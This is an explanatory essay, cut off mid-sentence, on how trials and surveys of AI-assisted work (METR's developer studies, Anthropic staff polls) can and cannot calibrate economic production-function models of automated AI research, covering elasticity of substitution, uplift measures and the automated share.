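# Using measurements of AI-assisted work to calibrate models of automated AI research

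## Background: two ways AI can add to research, and how models represent research output

AI systems can add to the output of an AI research laboratory in two ways. The first is augmentation, in which AI raises what a person produces while the person still does or directs the work. For example, an engineer who would have needed four hours to change the code that trains a model may finish in two with an AI coding tool. The second is substitution, in which AI does the work in place of a person. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out steps by itself, may write the same change, test it and keep it if the model improves, while no engineer spends any time on it.

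Both already happen. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes autoresearch, a project in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent experiment with the training code of a small language model. In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped and whose gains added up. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11 percent. Karpathy said that he had not found these changes himself.

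Forecasters of AI progress mostly need to know about agents that do research themselves. If AI makes a hundred engineers twice as fast, they do the work of two hundred, and the laboratory has to hire to get more, whereas it can run more agents by adding computing power. Most of the available data, however, is about engineers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for data to calibrate a model of AI research. They found none on the share of research budgets that laboratories spend on running AI researchers, but they did find reports of uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity. Their rough calculation from engineers' reported uplift suggests that since coding agents came out, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, has raised the productivity of AI research by around 9 percent.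 In their model, progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labor or compute if the figure were at least 15 percent. They also warn that their formula requires the total research effort that an extra unit of capability adds, which is different from the productivity effect of using AI.

The same measured uplift can come from quite different divisions of labor. In the example of the change that took two hours instead of four, the uplift is 2 however the work was divided. The engineer may have written the whole change while the tool completed lines. Or an agent may have written all of it in ten minutes, and the engineer spent two hours on review time, which means specifying, checking and repairing the work. If checking became much faster, the agent-written change would soon need almost no human time, whereas the engineer-written one would still need most of its two hours.

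### The production function

To connect measurements of this kind with forecasts, modelers use a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of its inputs. For AI research three inputs matter most:

R = F(human researchers, AI labor, experimental compute)

R is research output. AI labor is the number of AI systems doing research, adjusted for their speed and quality. Experimental compute is the computing power used to run research experiments, excluding what is used to run the AI systems.

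The autoresearch project shows why experiments need a separate entry. Each training run took about five minutes on a single H100, a data-center chip. Seven hundred runs at the full five minutes each would take 58 hours, which is more than the project's two days. An agent that thought twice as fast would have tested few extra changes on the same chip.

Most models use a further equation to turn research output, R, into progress, with improvements becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. They also rarely include all three inputs separately. Cunningham and colleagues combine all three, but doubt that anyone knows the shape of the function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use research compute and labor, and count labor as the sum of human and AI workers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*,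 separates human and AI labor but leaves out experimental compute. As Tadepalli acknowledges, the model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experiments could hold back automated research.

### The elasticity of substitution

The usual formula for two inputs is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [βx^ρ + (1−β)z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here Y is output, x and z are the quantities of the two inputs, such as research labor and experimental compute, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles Y. How much Y grows when only one input grows depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution.

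σ describes how a buyer who wants the most output for a given budget responds to prices. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to salaries, a laboratory will buy more compute per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. At σ = 0.5 the ratio rises by only half a percent, so the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on compute, while at σ = 2 the ratio rises by 2 percent and the share grows. Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) illustrates the difference with food, which took a larger share of people's incomes when it was scarcer because little else could replace it. In everyday usage, a tool "complements" engineers if it makes them more valuable, but the σ between the tool and the engineers can still be well above 1.

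Three values of σ serve as reference cases.

At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. Trammell and Korinek's examples are left and right shoes, or bicycle frames and wheels. An extra left shoe is useless without a right one, so the scarcer input determines output.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = x^β · z^(1−β). Each extra percent of x adds about β percent to output, however much x there already is, and the split of the budget between x and z never changes. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) represents AI research this way, with capital and the number of researchers as inputs.

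When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is a weighted sum of them. Whitfill and Wu treat human and AI labor this way, assuming that an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher already exists.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research labor and 100 units of experimental compute, with β = 1/2. Its initial output is then 100 for any value of σ. The table shows its output as labor grows and compute stays fixed, and adds two intermediate values of σ.

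| σ | Output when labor doubles | Output when labor grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 198 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 141 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 146 | 3,025 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 150 | 5,050 |

Except in the extreme case of fixed proportions, the rows show similar output after labor doubles. The gap between σ = 0.5 and perfect substitutes is 17 units, which ordinary measurement error could hide. After a hundredfold increase in labor, the same two rows differ by a factor of 25, and at σ = 0.5 output can never exceed 200, however much labor the laboratory adds. This makes σ hard to estimate from present-day uplift. Workers report gains by factors of about 1.4 to 4 in the surveys that Cunningham and colleagues collect, while forecasts of automated research concern increases in labor on the order of a hundredfold. Historical evidence has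 not settled the matter either, since Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ between labor and research compute fall on opposite sides of 1.

### Tasks

Many models divide the work more finely before they apply the formula. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an instance as a single performance of it. In an AI laboratory, finding the cause of a failed training run would be a task, and finding the cause of last Tuesday's failure would be an instance.

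Tadepalli lines up all the tasks of AI research from 0 to 1. AI can perform those up to a point α, and beyond it only people can. Within a task that AI can perform, human and AI labor replace each other freely. Across tasks they are complements, since any amount of well-written code is of little use if nobody has picked a worthwhile experiment. When a laboratory assigns its people and its AI systems so as to get the most research out of them, and AI labor is plentiful enough to cover its tasks, total output is again a CES function:

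R = [α^(1/σ) · X^ρ + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where X is AI labor, in researcher-equivalents, and L is human labor. The weights are no longer constants. As AI takes over more tasks, α rises and weight moves from people to machines. Augmentation could enter such a formula as an increase in the effective amount of L, whereas substitution works through α and X.

The formula also shows why augmentation and automation are hard to tell apart from outside. If AI takes over half of the tasks, researchers have twice as much time for each of the others. At the level of whole jobs, this looks like augmentation because researchers get more done with AI, even though AI has completely replaced them on half of the tasks. Cunningham and Shetty note that models in which AI speeds people up typically derive the speedup from automating some of the tasks that research requires.

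Korinek and colleagues derive a related result for a whole economy. In their model, AI lowers the cost of each instance of a task by the same amount whether it helps a worker or performs the instance alone. Suppose that AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, that people use it on 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, that it cuts the cost of each such instance by 0.45 log points (about 36 percent), and that labor receives 60 percent of income. Productivity then rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or roughly 3 percent. This result does not depend on the share of instances that AI automates, so to a first approximation productivity rises equally whether AI only assists workers or only replaces them. The two cases differ in who does the work and who receives the income. The gains are equal only if the cost savings are equal, which may not hold for an agent working alone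 in a laboratory. Still, a productivity figure by itself is weak evidence about whether AI is replacing workers.

The size of the gain also depends on how tasks combine. If they combine in fixed proportions, the slow tasks limit total output, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For example, making half of the work a hundred times faster without speeding up the other half slightly less than doubles total output. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on experiments with research agents, raises this as a real possibility for AI research if many bottlenecks remain and prove hard to overcome.

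### What a randomized trial compares

The cleanest evidence on augmentation comes from randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign tasks or workers to have access to AI or not. The groups should then be alike on average in difficulty, skill and everything else, so any difference in results beyond random variation is the effect of access to AI. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which software engineers chose their tasks, and the experimenters then assigned them to work with or without AI. If comparable tasks take four hours without AI and two with it, the uplift on those tasks is 2.

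Such a trial compares people who use AI with people who don't, and it has no group of AI systems working alone. It can therefore show that AI saves half of an engineer's time, but not whether the AI could have done the work without the engineer.

An uplift of 2 on some tasks also need not double output. Cunningham considers a person who spends a tenth of the working day on tasks that AI makes twice as fast, and who then reallocates their time to maximize output. Output rises by 5.3 percent if the fast and slow tasks must be done in fixed proportions, by 7.2 percent in the Cobb-Douglas case, and by 100 percent if they are perfect substitutes, because the person then does only the fast tasks. (These figures are not directly comparable to those in the table above, where one input grew and the other could not adjust.) The same trial result can therefore imply very different gains in output, depending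 on σ, which the trial did not measure.

A forecaster who has only augmentation data might try to answer two questions with them. The first is whether a measured uplift sets an upper or lower bound on the share of the old research work that AI has already taken over. The second, which is harder to answer, is what the substitution parameters are: how much AI labor counts for one human researcher, and the values of σ between people and AI systems and between research labor and experimental compute. A bound could hold even where the parameters can't be estimated, because it may need only an assumption about how tasks combine, while estimating the parameters requires data in which the inputs vary separately.

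## What trials and surveys of AI-assisted work measure

To answer either question, a forecaster first has to know what the existing studies record. In a trial of AI-assisted work it is usually a ratio of human time on comparable tasks:

uplift = human hours without AI / human hours with AI

Some studies compare output instead, such as the number of changes an engineer completes in equal amounts of time with and without AI. Others report the percentage change in the time a task takes. If AI changes the time by a fraction c, the uplift is 1/(1 + c), so a task that takes 25 percent longer has an uplift of 0.8. Survey respondents estimate the uplift themselves, so they have to imagine one side of the comparison, usually their own work without AI.

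### What the ratio leaves out

A trial has no group in which AI systems work alone, so even an uplift of 10 doesn't show that the work could continue without people. People still spend a tenth of their former time on it, and if they spent that time noticing that the agent had repaired the wrong fault, the work would be worthless without them.

The uplift ratio does not include the AI's own labor. A developer who asks a chatbot one question and a developer who leaves twenty agents running over lunch have the same uplift if both finish in half their usual time, although the second has used far more AI labor and paid for far more computing. AI labor is the X in the production function, and in some workplaces it is now large. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive AI agents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked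 six hours for every hour worked by employees by August 2026.

A trial also can't measure how a laboratory changes when it uses AI throughout, because the trial compares tasks done with and without AI by the same people, with the same colleagues and computers. According to Wilmers and colleagues, Anthropic has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, and its hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment. Human attention has become the bottleneck there. Even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce, so people now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents. Trials can also miss shortages of experimental compute. If every researcher in a laboratory gets faster, they all queue for the same chips, but a few developers on separate projects would never notice a shortage.

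### Three kinds of uplift

People who get an AI tool don't go on doing the same tasks. They move toward whatever the tool has made cheap, and the uplift then depends on whose list of tasks the comparison uses, the list from before AI or the list from after. METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems, therefore distinguishes three measures. Let t⁰ be the hours that one completion of a task takes without AI and t¹ the hours it takes with AI. Let x⁰ be the number of completions of each task that a person chooses without AI, and x¹ the number they choose with it. The value of a set of tasks is u(x), which could stand for profit or for the number of papers written. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give these formulas, in which Σ adds up all the tasks:

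uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift in value = u(x¹) / u(x⁰)

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

Under three assumptions, they come in a fixed order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The person must pursue a single objective, u, and divide their time to maximize it, which requires accurate beliefs about how much AI speeds up each task. Returns must also be constant, so that doing twice as much of every task exactly doubles u.

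The proof starts with the old tasks. Someone with AI could repeat them in Σ t¹x⁰ hours and produce the old value. The quickest way to produce that value with AI takes at most this long, and it may take less because a different mix of tasks may now be quicker. So the true saving in the time needed for a given value is at least the uplift on old tasks. Similarly, someone without AI could produce the new value by repeating the new tasks in Σ t⁰x¹ hours, but a different mix might be quicker, so the true saving is at most the uplift on new tasks. Under constant returns, the time needed is proportional to the value produced, so the saving in time equals the ratio of values, u(x¹)/u(x⁰).

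Economists have used this argument since the 1920s to show that the true cost of living lies between two price indices, one based on the old shopping basket and one on the new. Here, hours per task take the place of prices.

METR illustrates the three measures with a software engineer who works eight hours a day on two tasks, writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed code changes). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so without AI she completes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each task, and now completes four documents and eight pull requests.

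The old tasks took 8 hours and would now take 4 + 2 = 6, a ratio of 8/6, or an uplift of 33 percent. The new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 without AI, a ratio of 12/8, or an uplift of 50 percent. The gain in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests (the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights), it rises from √16 to √32, or by 41 percent. If instead she needed exactly one document for every pull request, she couldn't shift toward pull requests, and all three measures would equal 33 percent.

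In a harder case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour with or without AI. The value function stays the same, and she again divides her time equally. She completes four documents and 0.8 pull requests without AI, and four of each with it.

| | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
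| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

The bounds are close enough to be useful in the first case, but in the second the upper bound is three times the lower. This gap widens as the speedup grows, and the speedups that matter for forecasts of automated research are much larger than a factor of five.

Uplift can also be lower on new tasks than on old ones. METR points out that people allocate time according to the uplift they perceive, so an engineer who wrongly believes that AI speeds up debugging may do more of it. People may also use a tool today because they expect to be better at it next year.

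### Cadillac tasks

The upper bound overstates productivity gains most on what Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks, which a person would never have done without AI because they took too long, and now does in quantity because AI has made them quick. One of the two began to build personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a model could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had also reduced the time needed, but not by enough for him to bother. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes, but they think it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had massively increased. He had been building practically no apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little relative to the time they took.

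Suppose an app takes 100 hours to build without AI and 1 hour with it, and somebody who used to build none now builds four. AI has saved 4 × 99 = 396 hours on the new tasks and nothing on the old ones. If this person would have started building apps as soon as each took two hours, each app is worth about two hours of their time, and the real gain is 4 × (2 − 1) = 4 hours. The number of apps barely changes as the time per app falls from 100 hours to 2, and then jumps. Cunningham and Whitfill call this an L-shaped demand curve, and show that with such a curve the savings on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

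A study can also go wrong by taking its tasks from one list and its speedups from the other. METR finds this problem in an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by roughly 17 percent. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11 percent of work tasks, weighted by wages, in O*NET, a catalog of what each occupation does. They estimated from transcripts that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80 percent, a fivefold speedup, and multiplied 0.11 by ln 5. The weights come from the old tasks, so the result would be a lower bound if the speedups did too. But an O*NET entry covers many different tasks, and users bring Claude the ones on which it helps most. A fivefold speedup on the paragraphs that a translator pastes into a chatbot may not hold for the rest of the translator's work. METR argues that if people change their mix of tasks enough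 within each entry, even a huge speedup on the observed tasks could add hardly any value, and it considers 17 percent more likely too high than too low.

### METR's randomized trials

The trial by Becker and colleagues, which METR ran between February and June 2025, tested an earlier generation of AI tools but remains the reference point for later work. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI on it. They recorded the time each task actually took.

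Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer), which is an uplift of 0.84. The developers thought AI had sped them up, and according to METR they overestimated its effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. AI didn't seem to change which tasks they did, so the trial comes closest to measuring uplift on old tasks, and the uplift in value was probably about the same.

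METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that AI changed the time per task by −18 percent for returning developers (interval −38 to +9 percent) and by −4 percent for new recruits (interval −15 to +9 percent). These are uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, respectively. Both intervals include zero, and METR regards the data as only very weak evidence on how much the speedup had grown since early 2025.

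The main problem was the sample. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One explained that he avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective, but it attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI.

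A trial can understate uplift if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and that AI saves 10 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three. Over all ten, time falls from 100 hours to 69, an uplift of 1.45. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial measures an uplift of only 1.11. Randomization doesn't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that the developer submits.

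METR concludes that its raw result is probably a lower bound on the real effect for these developers, but it is hard to say how far below it is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalyzes the published data and finds a time saving of 6 percent over the whole sample, 12 percent on tasks for which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumes that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those observed, which gives a saving of 20 percent, or an uplift of 1.25. This is a rough guess, as TFD acknowledges, because the calculation uses only tasks that people were willing to submit. A task that takes twenty hours without AI and two with it would be far outside the range of these estimates.

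It is harder to tell which way other faults in the data bias the results. Some developers produced code of different quality, or wrote more tests and documentation, depending on whether they had AI. Those who ran agents found it hard to report their time, because they often worked on something unrelated while they waited. The tasks probably fall between the old list and the new one, since the developers chose them without knowing whether AI would be available. Because the most AI-friendly tasks are missing, the February figures come closest to measuring uplift on old tasks, and probably underestimate it.

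METR has considered several ways around the problem. Randomizing whole developers instead of tasks would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the enthusiasts, who would face weeks without AI. Higher pay and shorter experiments might persuade more people to comply. Another option is to give everyone the same task, which METR's newest trial does while also letting everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, METR, November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an already trained model. Some were assigned Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and others its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

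Neither group had to work without AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse. But the 1.8 is therefore the uplift of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. To compare Fable 5 with no AI, we would have to multiply 1.8 by the uplift of Opus 4.6 over no AI on the same task, which the pilot didn't measure. The 1.8 also doesn't correspond to any of the three uplifts for a working day, because people assigned a single task can't change what they do. It is a speedup on one task, and to average many such speedups into an uplift on old or new tasks, somebody would have to choose the weights.

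### METR's survey of value and speed

Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, because respondents don't have to give it up. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to produce work as valuable as last month's without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR asked separately about speed, meaning the difference in how long the tasks themselves take.

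The three value questions had medians between 1.4 and 2, and the speed question had a median of 3. The value questions were designed to measure uplift in value, while the speed question comes closest to measuring uplift on new tasks, so the medians are in the order that the inequality predicts. METR had expected an even wider gap because of tasks such as small websites. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would take thirty times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work. The overall speedup is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website has little value.

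METR found a meaningful discrepancy between answers to the question about months and the question about the fraction of value, which should give the same uplift if returns are constant. Either twice as much work isn't worth twice as much to the respondents, or they can't estimate such quantities very precisely. Imprecise estimates seem to explain at least part of the discrepancy. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who gave at least two value answers of 10 or more. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

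The median respondent also estimated an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to what the developers in the first trial believed about themselves at about that time, although their measured times showed a slowdown. The groups differ and the tools have improved greatly, so subtracting 40 percentage points would not correct the 2026 answers. But agreement between surveys is weak evidence that either is right. The sample is also unusual, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported lower gains than any other group.

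The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools, which is at least consistent with a sizable gain. METR puts little weight on this result, partly because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

### Self-reports at Anthropic

Employees at AI companies work closest to the research that forecasters care about, and the gains they report have risen quickly. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50 percent boost, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. In the surveys that Cunningham and colleagues had collected by mid-2026, the highest reported gain was a factor of about 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said in informal Slack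 polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a model called Mythos 5.

METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now and how long those would take without AI. If so, the figures are closest to uplift on new tasks and include all the Cadillac tasks, so part of the rise could come from people taking on more work they would never have attempted before. Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Kwa (2026) notes that coding is only part of the job.

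The polls also have more ordinary weaknesses. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and people's difficulty in giving calibrated answers. METR wants companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who might give less flattering answers.

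METR has since compared the self-reports with a measure of Anthropic's actual progress. It had access to internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of model ability had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people had answered them with little effort and an individual's gain isn't an acceleration of the whole company. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

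A reported uplift of 12 and a company moving about twice as fast can both be accurate. The first is one person's estimate of their own productivity, probably on new tasks. The second is close to an overall research speedup, which also depends on compute and on the work AI hasn't made faster. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, with signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

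## What models of AI replacing researchers need to know

If autonomous work does come to matter more, at Anthropic or elsewhere, forecasters will need quantities that no uplift ratio contains, such as the number of AI workers a laboratory can run and what each can do unaided. To see where they enter, leave experimental compute aside for a moment and line up the tasks of research from 0 to 1, as Tadepalli does. The CES formula then combines the output r(j) of every task j:

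R = [∫ r(j)^ρ dj]^(1/ρ)

r(j) = h(j) · l(j), if people do task j

r(j) = q(j) · n(j), if AI does task j

Here l(j) is the human time spent on the task, and h(j) is what people get done per hour, including what AI tools add. The number of AI workers on the task is n(j), and the output of each is q(j). In a model of this kind, substitution means that a task moves from the human line to the AI line.

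### Faster people, fewer human tasks, more AI workers

In conversation, people describe three different changes as AI speeding up research. An engineer may become faster at debugging, which raises h for that task. The laboratory may instead hand debugging to agents, which moves the task from the human line to the agent line and frees the engineer's hours for something else. The laboratory may then run more agents, which raises n without requiring anyone's work to change.

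Suppose two laboratories each have 100 researchers spread evenly over all tasks, an output of 100, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.5. The first buys tools that make its researchers six times as fast at half of the tasks. They shift time toward the slower half, keeping 29 percent of their hours on the faster one, and output rises to 202. The second gives the same half of the tasks to 100 AI workers, each as good at them as a researcher. Its researchers move entirely to the other half, and output rises to 200. Output per researcher is nearly the same in both laboratories, so that measure alone can't distinguish AI that speeds researchers up from AI that replaces them on some tasks.

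The two laboratories differ once they have money for more inference compute, the computing power that runs AI models. The laboratory with agents can double its AI workers and reach 267, or run 10,000 of them and reach 396. The human tasks keep it below 400. The laboratory with tools has no AI workers to multiply, and a second subscription for each engineer would do little.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) uses nearly the same equations for any kind of research, from cancer drugs to software. Its machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. In the model, people are equally productive at every task and their productivity never changes, so AI can't make anyone faster at a task. The model does distinguish between machines getting better at the tasks they already do and machines taking over more tasks.

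In one of his examples, σ = 0.5 and machines do half of the tasks on a third of the research budget, which means they produce about four times as much per dollar as people do. If the machines become 1 percent more productive, progress speeds up by a third of a percent, because a small improvement speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of spending. If they instead take over all the remaining tasks, with the same average advantage over people, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. If machines produced only as much per dollar as people, they would take half of the budget, and giving them the remaining tasks would add nothing.

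This result differs from the example of the laboratory whose output doubled when AI workers equaled its researchers. Those AI workers were added to the existing staff, whereas Jones holds the total research budget fixed. A forecast of what automation adds therefore needs to include the cost of AI workers as well as the tasks they can do.

### Two families of model

Cunningham and Shetty sort models of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, into two families. In the first, AI makes human researchers faster, typically by automating some of their tasks. They place Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), Benjamin Jones's model and Kwa's in this family. In the second, AI can already do what a human researcher does, and the cost of computing limits how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. Better algorithms lower that cost, so the same chips can run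 more AI researchers, which find further improvements. Davidson (2021) and Eth and Davidson (2025) are in this family.

The speedup models describe an early stage of recursive self-improvement and the workforce models describe a late one, although even an early-stage model can predict explosive growth. A speedup model depends heavily on the automated share and on σ between tasks, because the tasks left to people limit the overall speedup. A pure workforce model sets the automated share to 1 and instead requires the compute used per AI researcher and σ between research labor and experimental compute.

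Augmentation data aren't enough to calibrate some speedup models, which require substitution data just as the workforce models do. When the speedup comes from automated tasks, as in Jones's equations, calibrating even an early-stage model requires knowing which tasks AI has taken over from people.

The families also overlap. Cunningham and Shetty place *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) among the workforce models. It represents research as a network of sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in the others, and higher economic output funds more research. Its simulation combines fully automated software research with 5 percent automation elsewhere, so it requires an automated share for each sector. It also requires the growth rate of that share, because the paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth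 if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. A single measurement of the share can't show how fast it is spreading.

Cunningham and Shetty find both families of models awkward for describing the present, because agents already make discoveries on their own but don't replace researchers. For example, a speedup model could count the 20 useful changes from Karpathy's agent only as an increase in his productivity, although he wasn't doing the work. A workforce model would treat the agent as a researcher, which implies that enough copies of it could replace him. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model avoids both problems by assuming that agents can find only the easier improvements.

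### Search tools and human judgment

In a third approach, AI never joins the workforce. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat it as a tool for searching very large sets of possibilities. Their production function is

new ideas = ω × existing ideas × scientists

where ω, the productivity of science, is the product of productivity at four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing something to try, and testing it. In their example, a team wants a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. At the idea stage it combines existing knowledge to decide what sort of molecule might work, and at the design stage it picks candidates for the laboratory. Thirty existing ideas already allow more than a billion combinations. The team can examine only a few, so AI is valuable if it directs the team to better ones.

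Agrawal and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) that shows how people and algorithms might divide research work. An algorithm altered defendants' mug shots in ways that made pretrial release more likely. People then compared the original and altered faces and named the differences, which were how well-groomed and how "full-faced" the defendants looked. The algorithm detected a pattern that people were unlikely to notice, but people were needed to turn it into a hypothesis.

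Agrawal and colleagues use "judgment" to include recognizing which anomalies matter, guessing at causes and weighing conflicting aims. They assume that scientists will keep an advantage over AI in judgment for about ten years, and don't rule out that AI will acquire it later. They cite Cavalli (2024), which found that laboratories specializing in protein structure hired more biologists after the arrival of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts those structures, because somebody had to check and interpret the predictions. This is good evidence that making predictions easier to produce can raise the demand for people who validate them, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning, where, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, researchers can test a design by running code, thousands of times a day.

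They contrast their approach with Jones's, which they describe as focused on automation and substitution. They also differ from Jones in multiplying the stages together, so making one stage ten times as productive makes science ten times as productive, however slow the other stages are. They write a good deal about bottlenecks, but their product formula gives bottlenecks much less force than Jones's equations do at σ = 0.5.

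Augmentation data suit this model well. Its inputs are the productivity of scientists who use AI at each stage of research and the share of scientists who know how to use it. The share matters because Agrawal and colleagues find that better AI adds more to output when more scientists know how to use it. Trials could in principle measure productivity, and surveys could measure the share. The model has no AI workers, so a forecaster studying research that continues without people has to use one of the other families of models and supply its parameters.

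### The automated share

The automated share f is the share of human research time before AI that went to tasks AI now does without human time. It is easy to confuse with a related figure that Jones uses, the share of all tasks that machines do. If machines did half of all tasks before AI, and AI then takes on half of the work people were doing, the machine share rises from 50 to 75 percent, while f is 50 percent.

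The machine share of today's work and f can even move in opposite directions, because new tools create new tasks for people. These tasks lower the machine share but don't change f, which counts only the tasks on the old list. Jones cites Bronwyn Hall's comments on particle physics, where computers enormously improved some key tasks, yet the share of important tasks done by people stayed high.

One way to estimate such a share is to use a benchmark. Jones proposes PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately gradable tasks. The best AI system at the time, in 2025, could do 21 percent of them. To turn this figure into f, one would have to weight the tasks by the hours people spend on them and add the work that replication leaves out, most importantly choosing what to study.

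### Automatable and automated

A laboratory with a fixed budget will give a task to AI only if AI gets more done per dollar. In Jones's model the condition is

(q/μ) / (h/w) ≥ 1

where μ is the hourly cost of an AI worker and w the hourly cost of a researcher. Suppose a researcher who costs $100 an hour finds two bugs an hour, while an AI worker that costs $5 an hour finds one bug every two hours. The AI worker is four times slower but finds five times as many bugs per dollar, so it gets the job. At $50 an hour it would find half as many per dollar as the researcher, who would keep the job, although the AI worker's ability is the same in both cases.

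Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automatability from automation. Research is automatable when AI can, by itself and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. It is automated when AI actually does the work. People may go on doing automatable research for years because organizations change slowly or regulation requires it.

An observed f can thus be lower than the share that AI could take over at equal cost. It can also be higher if a laboratory gives work to agents at a loss, either to learn how to use them or because it can't hire anyone. A model that estimates when research becomes automatable needs the cost comparison for each task, whereas a model of today's laboratory needs f.

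### The number and quality of AI workers

For the supply of AI labor, Cunningham and colleagues use

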